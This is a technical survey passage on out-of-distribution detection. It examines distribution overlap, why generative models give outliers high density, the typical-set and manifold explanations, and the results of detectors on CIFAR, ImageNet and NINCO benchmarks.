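| Coordinates | Shift of 0.1 in each, independent | Same shift, every pair correlated at 0.1 | Total distance between centres fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 3,072 | 0.003 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

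If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.1, 3,072 coordinates carry only as much evidence about a uniform shift as ten independent ones. Photographs behave somewhat like this, since their brightness varies and a slightly brighter picture is therefore weak evidence that it is an outlier. Correlation can also help. If the outliers are higher by 0.1 in half of the coordinates and lower by 0.1 in the other half, the error at 3,072 coordinates is 0.002, because ordinary inputs rarely vary in that pattern.

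In the last column, the total difference is fixed, so extra coordinates neither help nor hurt. For example, an outlier may differ from an ordinary input in one small detail, and photographing both at a higher resolution may reveal nothing more about that detail.

### When no input is decisive

Far out in the tails of the two Gaussians, a single input can be overwhelming evidence for one source. A stricter condition, called strict overlap, rules this out. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies it for causal inference, where researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. The condition requires that everybody's probability of treatment, given all that the researchers measured about them, lies between η and 1 − η. If we put outliers in place of treated people and set α = 1/2, then no input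 is more than (1 − η)/η times as probable under one source as under the other. For η = 0.1, that factor is nine.

Under this condition, the average of any feature can differ between the two sources by only a limited number of its standard deviations, 2.67 when η = 0.1. An input's position along the line joining the two centres is such a feature, so the limit also applies to the distance between the centres. This limit doesn't grow with the number of coordinates, so the largest possible average difference per coordinate shrinks as coordinates are added. For independent coordinates with standard deviation 1, the average difference is at most 2.67 with one coordinate, 0.27 with a hundred and 0.048 with 3,072.

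The limit is much weaker when coordinates are correlated, because a common factor makes the spread along some directions very large. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the bound at 3,072 coordinates is 0.84, which is almost no constraint. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that with many measurements, two populations under strict overlap must either be nearly balanced on average or have most of their variance in a few directions. They regard this as a problem for causal inference, which needs comparable people in both groups, but the same theorem can help an engineer who wants to separate two populations.

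The theorem doesn't cover the shifted Gaussians because their density ratio is unbounded. D'Amour and colleagues point out that two different Gaussians never satisfy strict overlap. But one of their results does apply. The share of inputs whose less likely source still has at least a 10% probability is at most ten times the Bayes error. For 3,072 independent coordinates, this bound is 2.8%, and the exact share is 0.8%.

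Strict overlap can also hold in any number of dimensions. D'Amour and colleagues describe one such case, in which the two populations differ only in how often each value of a hidden category occurs. Suppose that 70% of ordinary photographs and 30% of outliers are taken by day and the rest at night, and that day pictures follow the same distribution in both sources, as do night pictures. Then no input is more than 7/3 times as probable under one source as under the other. The Bayes error at α = 1/2 is 0.3 for any number of pixels, because the only information in the pixels that helps distinguish the sources is whether it was day.

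### More coordinates do not reveal Q

The detector that achieves an error of 0.003 on the shifted Gaussians was designed with the knowledge that outliers are slightly higher in every coordinate. If Q's centre can instead lie in any direction from P's, at the same distance of 5.54, a learner trained only on ordinary data has no basis for choosing one direction over another.

Averaged over all directions, the outliers are spread evenly around the origin, so only their distance from it helps distinguish them from ordinary inputs. Their squared distance averages 3,103, against 3,072 for ordinary inputs, with a standard deviation of about 78. Ranking inputs by distance, which is the same as ranking them by their density under P, gives an AUC of 0.61 for every direction, and no other ranking can guarantee more. A distance-based detector that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs misses about 89% of the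 outliers, whereas a detector designed for a known direction misses about 5 in 100,000 at the same acceptance rate.

So even when a large number of coordinates makes overlap negligible, not knowing Q can harm the learner as much as before. The resulting failure can look like a defect of the trained model. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained normalizing flows, which are generative models that compute an exact density for each input, on Gaussian data. The outliers came from a Gaussian with a different mean and the same entropy. For some network designs, the AUC approached 1/2 as the dimension grew. The paper does not attribute this to dimension alone. But if the total distance between the means stays at 1, the AUC of the true density also approaches 1/2. With 3,072 coordinates it is 0.504, while the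 best possible ranking has an AUC of 0.76.

### High density where nothing ever lands

The density score can do worse than chance. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles assign higher densities to photos of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to their own training images. Yet samples from these models never look like house numbers. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) explain this with the typical set, the inputs whose log-density is close to its average under the model. Nearly all of a model's samples come from this set, which need not contain the inputs of highest density.

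Let P be a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. Its typical set is a thin shell at distance √d from the centre. With 3,072 coordinates the shell's radius is 55.4, and a sample's distance from the centre has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Let Q be a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.9 in each coordinate, so that its samples lie close to a shell of radius 49.9. The density of P on Q's shell is about 10^127 times as high as on P's own shell, but the ball inside Q's shell has only about 10^-141 of the volume of the ball inside P's, so P almost never produces an input near Q's shell.

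The outliers have the higher density, but a detector can still separate them almost perfectly by rejecting inputs too close to the centre.

| Coordinates | Bayes error at α = 1/2 | AUC of the density score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |
| 3,072 | 0.00002 | almost 0 |

An equation in Kim and colleagues' analysis accounts for both columns. With a perfect model, the average log-density of ordinary inputs minus that of outliers equals

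KL(Q‖P) − (H(P) − H(Q)).

H is the entropy, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. KL(Q‖P) is the log-ratio of Q's density to P's, averaged over outliers, and it measures how much evidence a typical outlier gives that it came from Q rather than P. With 3,072 coordinates, the evidence is 32 and the entropy difference is 324, so the average log-density under P is 292 higher for outliers than for samples from P. Both terms are proportional to d. As d increases, the growing evidence makes detection easier, but density becomes a worse guide to which inputs are outliers because the entropy difference grows faster.

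Kim and colleagues prove that when the entropy difference exceeds the evidence and P has independent coordinates, the lower bound on the gap falls in proportion to the dimension, even for a nearly perfect model. They tested this prediction by reducing images to a smaller number of roughly independent components before training a flow. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and images of house numbers as the outliers, the AUC was 0.08 for 1,024 components and 0.35 for 30. The AUC stayed below chance throughout, so high dimension worsened a failure that had another cause. On 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns, the density score had an AUC below 1/2 only once.

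Nalisnick and colleagues turned their explanation into a test that rejects a batch of inputs if its average log-density is too far above or below the training average. When the flow model Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, against 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. The test failed in some other cases, such as when they trained Glow on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The log-densities of CIFAR images then had nearly the same distribution as those of the faces. No test that uses only the average log-density can tell these two sources apart, whatever the batch size.

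### Could CIFAR-10 contain house numbers?

Nalisnick and colleagues write about the typical set of the trained model. Later work applied the idea to the true data distribution, and Zhang and colleagues dispute that version. If a perfect model of CIFAR-10 gave high density to images of house numbers, those images would lie in the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, and perfect detection would be impossible. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible because people never confuse the two sources.

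The premise is doubtful for CIFAR-10, but shared support is weak evidence of implausibility in high dimensions. The narrower Gaussian lies entirely within P's support, yet a detector errs on only 1 in 50,000 inputs. At that rate, it would usually make no errors on a test set of 10,000 images, so good measured performance doesn't rule out shared support.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that when the supports overlap, a wrong model can detect outliers better than a perfect one. To show this, they treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution, drew 40,000 samples from it and trained a second, smaller model on them for only 50 epochs. The second model fit the data less well (3.67 bits per coordinate against 3.45), but it had an AUC of 0.98 against celebrity faces, while the true density had 0.96. This is possible because the best score is the ratio of P's density to Q's, and a poor estimate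 of P's density can happen to be closer to that ratio than P's density itself.

Their objection to the typical set itself is stronger. Take 100 coin flips that each come up heads with probability 3/4. Typical sequences have about 75 heads, so the sequence of 100 heads is not typical, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any single sequence with 75. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with 100 heads gives a set of the same size and higher probability. P therefore gives no reason to reject 100 heads. The reason has to come from Q, where a coin stuck on heads is a more plausible fault than one that produces a particular mixed sequence. A typicality test thus depends on a guess about the outliers, as the other density-based scores do.

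### Errors too small to notice

Zhang and colleagues propose that the supports are disjoint and that the models estimate the density wrongly on images of house numbers. They concede that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint, but they can establish how small an estimation error would be enough to make detection fail.

In their example, P is uniform on a million inputs and Q is uniform on 10,000 others. A model moves 1% of the probability from P's inputs to Q's, in equal parts. Each outlier then has probability 10^-6 and each ordinary input slightly less, so the density score gives every outlier a higher score than any ordinary input. The model's average log-likelihood on ordinary data, initially −13.8155, falls by only about 0.01. If Q covers just 100 inputs, moving one ten-thousandth of the probability is enough, and the log-likelihood falls by about 0.0001. This model produces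 an outlier once in 10,000 samples on average, so an engineer who judged it by its samples or its likelihood would consider it excellent.

The same thing can happen with images if the outliers occupy far less volume than the ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues think this is likely for smooth images such as house numbers, because there are many more ways to arrange pixels into a texture than into a smooth surface.

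They also retrained PixelCNN++, an existing model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. The ordinary data were FashionMNIST, small pictures of clothing, and the outliers were MNIST's handwritten digits. Over five runs with standard training, the average log-likelihood on clothing was −1,550 and the AUC was 0.097. They then trained five more models to raise the likelihood of clothing and lower that of digits. This raised the AUC to 1.000 and lowered the average log-likelihood on clothing to −1,562. Log-likelihoods of identically trained models varied by 6 or 7 from run to run, so the drop of 12 was about twice that variation.

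This experiment shows that the architecture can represent a good model of clothing that gives digits low density. It doesn't show that standard training could find such a model, because the second group of models were trained on samples from Q. It also doesn't show the true density of digits under the clothing distribution, because both groups fit the clothing almost equally well.

### The defence: a simple model fails too

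Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt that the failures show a flaw in deep models. They fitted a plain multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10 and ranked images by their density under it. Its AUC for detecting images of house numbers was 0.02, worse than a deep model's 0.16.

A Gaussian is a very poor estimate of how photographs are distributed, so this result alone is compatible with estimation error. Its cause is still simple to identify, because a Gaussian model's average log-density on a dataset depends only on the dataset's means, variances and correlations. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 images in the directions that the model penalizes most. This difference is a property of the images, so it affects any model that matches these statistics.

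Wang and colleagues then built a better detector from the same Gaussian. It predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones. For ordinary images the prediction errors are uncorrelated, so the detector rejects an image if errors in different rows are correlated. The AUC against house numbers rose from 0.02 to 0.95. The Gaussian's parameters thus contained the information needed to detect house numbers, but the density score did not use it. Against celebrity faces, the new score did worse than density, with an AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.77.

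They answered the charge of estimation error most directly with an experiment in which they knew the true distribution. It was a variational autoencoder, a model that turns a short random code into an image, which they had trained on CIFAR-10. They made outliers by setting half of each code to zero. These outliers had higher density than ordinary samples under the true model, as the Gaussian shells would suggest. Two other models, trained on 80,000 samples from the autoencoder, also generally gave the outliers higher density. For one of them, an energy-based model, the densities of the two groups overlapped much more than they should have. Researchers had praised such models for giving images of house numbers low density, but here the tendency to give outliers lower density was an error.

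The experiment refutes the general claim that a correct density must be low on outliers. It doesn't show whether a correct density would be low on house numbers, because Wang and colleagues built their outliers from the autoencoder's codes. They conclude that data of this size can't answer the question for real images.

Whether the CIFAR-10 and house-number distributions share support makes little difference to detection. Suppose the distribution behind CIFAR-10 does produce house numbers, with some small probability. A detector that rejects all house numbers and nothing else would have a false-alarm rate equal to that probability and a miss rate of zero. If none of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images is a house number, the probability is below 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence, and so is the equal-error rate for this pair.

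### Thin surfaces and noisy sensors

Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. According to the manifold hypothesis, they lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Kim and colleagues quote estimates of 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 19 for house numbers, from a method that compares distances between neighbouring images. Another method gives 11 and 7. Such methods tend to underestimate the number of dimensions when it is large.

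If this picture is right, overlap between unrelated sources would be a coincidence. Two surfaces placed at random in a space of 3,072 dimensions don't meet unless their dimensions add up to at least 3,072, and here the sum is only 45 (26 + 19). Real image surfaces aren't placed at random, since a blurred photograph of a wall might belong to several datasets. But even surfaces that cross usually share only a lower-dimensional piece, which has probability zero under both sources, so the sources overlap only if the surfaces coincide over a whole patch.

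Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, use such surfaces to explain the high densities. They assume that the surfaces of P and Q do not meet, because detection would otherwise be ill-posed. A model can put negligible probability on the outliers' lower-dimensional surface and still have a high density there, since the surface takes up almost no volume. In their simplest example, ordinary data lie near a flat sheet and the outliers near a line. Suppose that both extend about 1 unit and are 10^-7 thick, and that the model assigns one millionth of its probability to the line. The density on the line is then ten times that on the sheet.

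This account is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that the model is wrong, and with Nalisnick and colleagues' view that the outliers sit in a region of high density and little probability. It also explains why the failure occurs only when the outliers are simpler than the ordinary data. If the outliers' surface had more dimensions than the ordinary data's surface, a high density along it would add up to a lot of probability, and the model would generate outliers. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the dimension of the model's surface around each input, and accept the input only if both the density and the dimension are high.

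Even if noiseless images from different sources lie on disjoint surfaces, every camera sensor adds noise. If that noise is Gaussian, every image has positive density under every source. All sources then have the same support, so the impossibility theorem applies to them.

Noise causes substantial error only when clean images from the two sources are nearly identical. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and two fixed scenes differ by 10 in a single value, the Bayes error at α = 1/2 is 0.16. If they differ by 10 in a hundred of the 3,072 values, it is about 10^-23. Even if each source contains a trillion scenes, and every scene from one differs at least this much from every scene from the other, assigning an image to the source of the nearest scene has an error probability below 10^-11.

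Noise can also help separate two sources. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, argue that the pattern of noise depends on the equipment, the conditions and the scene. They built a detector that models an image's fine detail given its coarse content. The narrower Gaussian gives an idea of how much the noise could help. If two cameras photograph the same known scene and one has 10% less noise than the other, we can identify the camera from the 3,072 values with an error rate of 1 in 50,000.

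The theorem depends on whether real sensor noise has tails that reach every possible image. Nobody can check this, because the relevant events would never occur in any dataset. A learner can perfectly handle a pair with disjoint supports. Replacing one billionth of P with Gaussian noise that covers the whole space makes the pair unlearnable, although no detector's false-alarm rate changes by more than one billionth.

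## Image benchmarks and learned features

The theorems don't establish how much the distributions of real images overlap, but researchers can look for overlap in the benchmarks they use to compare detectors. Each benchmark pairs a dataset of ordinary images with several outlier datasets, labeled "far" or "near". For CIFAR-10, MNIST's digits are a standard far dataset, and CIFAR-100 is a standard near one because its photographs look much the same but show other classes.

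Fang and colleagues describe far outliers as different from the ordinary images in both content and style, and near outliers as similar in content or style. They formalize the far case by requiring the supports of P and Q to lie more than some fixed distance apart, which rules out overlap and makes detection learnable for suitable classes of detectors. They suggest that some near tasks may involve overlap, so that their impossibility theorems would apply, but they don't identify a task where this happens.

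The word "near" is misleading here. Fang and colleagues list MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, as a near benchmark, although digits are easy to tell apart from clothing. When Zhang and colleagues trained density models to assign higher density to clothing than to digits, the AUC was 1.000.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Most recent papers use OpenOOD, a shared benchmark with fixed sets of outliers, and report the AUC and the fraction of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

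One long-standing detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features (the numbers in a late layer of a network) lie from the training features, relative to the usual spread. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes it as a baseline. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) and *TINS* (2026) instead use CLIP, a network trained on web images and their captions. Their detectors compare an image with the names of the known classes and with "negative" texts that stand for everything else. The table gives results with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data.

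| Detector | Training data of the network | Outliers from CIFAR-100 | Outliers from MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* | CIFAR-10 | AUC 0.836, 53% missed | AUC 0.901, 27% missed |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | Captioned web images | AUC 0.918, 37% missed | AUC 1.000, none missed |
| *TINS* | Captioned web images | AUC 0.923, 31% missed | AUC 1.000, none missed |

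Training with auxiliary outliers also helps. Wan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and rejected images whose largest class probability was low. This method missed an average of 48% of outliers across two near sets (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) and 32% across four far ones (digits, house numbers, textures and places). Outlier exposure reduced these figures to 20% and 13%, and their variant of it to 17% and 11%.

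Far outliers are not always easier to detect than near ones. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, the same network with outlier exposure missed 31% of near outliers and 55% of far ones. On the OpenOOD benchmark for CIFAR-100, *TINS* missed 33% of near outliers and only 3% of far ones.

### What a score implies about overlap

For any detector, the overlap s between P and Q (the integral of the smaller density) is at most F + M. If M is larger than F, randomly rejecting some of the inputs the detector accepts can make both errors equal to M/(1 + M − F), so the pair's equal-error rate is at most that value. These bounds hold whatever the detector was trained on, even outliers, provided that the test images are new.

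For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the result from *TINS* gives s ≤ 0.05 + 0.31 = 0.36 and an equal-error rate of at most 0.24. Part of this detector learns during testing, but the bound still holds if the test images arrive in random order, because someone who already knows P and Q learns nothing from the other images about which distribution a given image came from.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports an AUC of 100.00% for CIFAR-10 against MNIST, which means at least 99.995% before rounding. Ignoring sampling error, the bound s²/2 ≤ 1 − AUC then gives s ≤ 0.01, so a learner built for this pair could stay within about 0.01 of the best risk at every outlier share. But s could still be above zero, so this result doesn't prove that the pair is learnable in the sense of the theorems.

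A poor score implies much less. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC of 0.901 against MNIST can't be due to overlap, because other detectors separate the same two datasets almost perfectly. The same is true of the 55% of far outliers that outlier exposure missed on CIFAR-100.

Swapping the roles of the two datasets shows this even for the near pair. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, *TINS* has an AUC of only 0.823 and misses 51%. Overlap is symmetric, and so is the best possible AUC, because reversing a ranking turns a detector for one direction into a detector for the other. The AUC is 0.923 in the first direction, so some ranking must reach 0.923 in the second. At least 0.10 of the shortfall therefore comes from the detector.

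Papers on detection often use "overlap" to describe where samples fall for a particular detector, rather than overlap between the distributions themselves. For example, *OODD* (2025), which updates a dictionary of features during testing, notes that the tails of near outliers and ordinary samples "overlap considerably". A different detector may separate them.

No test score can establish overlap, because some detector can always separate two finite sets of images with no image in common, even if only by memorizing them. Evidence for overlap has to come from elsewhere, such as people who look at the images and can't decide which distribution they belong to.

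### Ordinary objects among the outliers

In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the outlier sets that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet-1K. The ordinary data were ImageNet-1K itself, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They counted an image as an outlier only if it contained no object from any of those classes, even in the background.

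| Outlier set | Share of images with an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors affect whole categories. Places contains hayfields, for example, and hay is an ImageNet class. Others come from incidental objects, such as a plate in a photograph labelled "table knife".

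Errors like these penalize good detectors. A vision transformer recognized a pole beside an empty desert road and accepted the image, which was scored as a miss. A weaker network recognized nothing and rejected the image, which was scored as correct. On Species, more than 85% of the outliers that one strong detector accepted contained an ImageNet object. If a detector accepts 95% of the outlier images that contain ImageNet objects, as it would for ordinary images, it will miss at least 57% of the Places images, however well it handles the true outliers.

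These are labelling mistakes, and cleaning the dataset removes them. True ambiguity is rarer. Bitterwolf and colleagues excluded unclear images from their count, and these made up at most 6.7% of any sample. Some images are unclear because of how the class is defined. ImageNet's orangutan class lists both the common name and the Latin name of the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan matches the common name but not the Latin one. Other images are unclear because the photograph leaves out a distinguishing feature. Elephant seals differ from sea lions partly in having no external ears, but a photograph taken from the wrong side may not show whether the animal has them. Only this second kind of ambiguity resembles the overlap in the theorems.

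Heavy contamination doesn't imply a large s. Suppose that all the contaminated images in Places belong to ten ImageNet classes, such as hay, corn and seashore, and that the thousand classes are equally common. A detector that rejects those ten classes catches every contaminated image and raises the false-alarm rate by only one percentage point. So the contaminated images add at most 0.01 to s, even though they make up most of the outliers. But nothing in ImageNet indicates which ten classes to reject. This is the same problem as with the bad cell.

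To provide a clean test, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image by hand. With ImageNet-1K as the ordinary data, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* still missed 61% of NINCO. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), four detectors on one pretrained network missed between 52% and 57%. So contamination can't fully explain poor near-OOD scores. Overlap probably doesn't explain them either, since Bitterwolf and colleagues could tell NINCO's classes from ImageNet's.

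### A training class among the outliers

The mistake can also lie in the training data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents, far worse than chance. The supposed outliers were memos, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector had used those same memos as examples of ordinary documents, so it correctly accepted them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained, the AUC rose to 0.911.

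A linear classifier trained with labels for both groups had separated the memos perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. Balachandran used this contrast to build a test for leaks, which flags an experiment when a linear classifier trained with labels is nearly perfect but the best detector without labelled outliers has an AUC below 0.65. The test flagged 18 of 20 experiments with deliberate leaks and 1 of 32 clean ones.

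Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard benchmark pairs. It raised an alarm for only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair, not to a leak. The test raises an alarm only if the labelled classifier separates the two datasets almost perfectly using the network's features. The result comes from a single-author preprint, but if it holds up, this near pair, on which detectors do so badly, has almost no overlap, and the detectors fail because they don't know in which direction the outliers lie. Across 19 other clean settings, some of them with text, labelled classifiers had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labelled outliers matched them.

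### How features create overlap

Most detectors use a network's features instead of the image, and the features of two distributions can overlap even when their images don't. Let P produce the points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) with equal probability, and let Q produce (−1, 5) and (1, 5). A detector that uses the second coordinate makes no errors. Suppose that the two points of P are two known classes, and that a network learns to tell them apart. The first coordinate is enough for that, so the network may ignore the second.

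If the classifier's only feature is the first coordinate, P and Q have the same distribution over that feature, with half of the probability at −1 and half at 1. The overlap s rises from 0 to 1, the equal-error rate rises from 0 to 1/2, and every ranking of the feature's values has an AUC of 1/2. More data from P won't help, because the labels don't depend on the second coordinate.

No feature map can lower the Bayes error, because a detector that computes features from an image and then decides is itself a detector on images. When a new network improves a benchmark score, its features either keep a difference between in-distribution images and outliers that the old features had lost, or make that difference easier to find.

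Outliers can be hard to detect even if the features preserve their difference from the training data, as with the Gaussians shifted in an unknown direction. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the outliers' mean is higher by 5 in one of them. A detector that uses only that feature has an AUC of 0.9998, while one that measures distance from the centre has an AUC of about 0.7. With 32 features, the distance detector's AUC would be about 0.96.

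### The claim of irreducible errors

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a position paper by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, bases a general criticism on these two failures. Scores from a classifier measure how unusual an input's features are or how uncertain its label is, not the probability that the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues argue that this mismatch causes irreducible errors.

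In the simplest experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified them with 95% accuracy. With dogs as outliers, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.537. In a plot of the features' two main directions of variation, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. The network never had to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so this experiment repeats the two-coordinate example with real photographs.

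Uncertainty also fails to identify outliers when ordinary images are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain several labelled objects, so even a good classifier's predictions for them are uncertain. Li and colleagues found that the usual uncertainty scores separate these photographs from outliers with an AUC of only about 0.6. A detector based on the largest class probability missed 66.5% of outliers on average across 14 networks and three outlier sets.

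One of their examples, the "striped" class of Textures, is weaker than it looks. They report that uncertainty scores do no better than chance on this class because networks confidently give its images an ImageNet label. But Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the images often show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, so the network's confident label is correct for those images.

Li and colleagues measured the irreducible error by training a linear classifier to separate ordinary images from outliers by their features. They treat its shortfall from a perfect AUC as error that no feature-based method can avoid. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of near outliers, the shortfall was still over 5% for their largest network, a DINOv2 model trained on an internet-scale set of images.

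"Irreducible" is too strong, for two reasons. First, a linear classifier isn't necessarily the best detector for a given set of features. If P always produces 0 and Q produces −1 or 1 with equal probability, every linear ranking has an AUC of 1/2, while the distance from 0 separates them perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance is also nonlinear, so the linear classifier's error doesn't limit it. Second, the features can change, so an error that is unavoidable with one network's features doesn't establish the Bayes error of the images. Li and colleagues would probably accept this second point, since they write that detection isn't "fundamentally difficult" and that a dog should clearly be distinguishable from cars and trucks.

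Their other main experiment concerns the buried difference. They used samples of the outliers to choose which directions in feature space to keep, and this raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions depended on the outliers. The 32 that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. This happens because the detector has no access to Q, the same obstacle that is behind the theorem about all outlier distributions, and it does not depend on overlap.

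### What better features change

A natural response is to use a network that has learned more than the known classes. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels, without training it further. On the hardest of nine image pairs, the AUC was 0.864 with the small version, 0.923 with the medium one and 0.970 with the large one. By the bound above, the large version's AUC implies that s is at most 0.24 for that pair, while the small version's implies only that s is at most 0.52.

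Further training on the known classes can undo some of the benefit of pretraining. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 is a strong detector without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K lowered its results on three of four outlier sets. We would expect this if training on labels leads a network to discard information it doesn't need to predict them.

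Pretraining doesn't help every detector. Seleznova and colleagues compared networks with similar accuracy on the known classes, with and without pretraining on a large general dataset. Detectors that use regular structure in the features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, did best on pretrained networks. Those that rely on uncertainty or other abnormal behaviour often got worse.

Accuracy on the known classes is also an unreliable guide to detection. Li and colleagues found that accuracy and detection AUC rose roughly together across 54 networks, except among the most accurate, where the pretraining data mattered more. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained, along with four vision transformers, and found that higher accuracy did not guarantee better detection. The two findings are compatible because the first study compares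 small and large networks of many kinds, while the second mostly holds the architecture fixed.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining helps, but they don't think it solves the problem. On ImageNet-OOD, a detector based on the largest class probability missed 83% of outliers with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest DINOv2. They also found a sudden improvement among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Such a network may have been trained on the outliers, or at least on their classes. If so, it is closer to a learner with samples from Q than to one with access only to P, and its score doesn't indicate how well it would detect outliers that nobody collected.

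Adding outliers to the training data has the same limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on two classes of CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, outlier class. The network then recognized bottles and cans as outliers but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.
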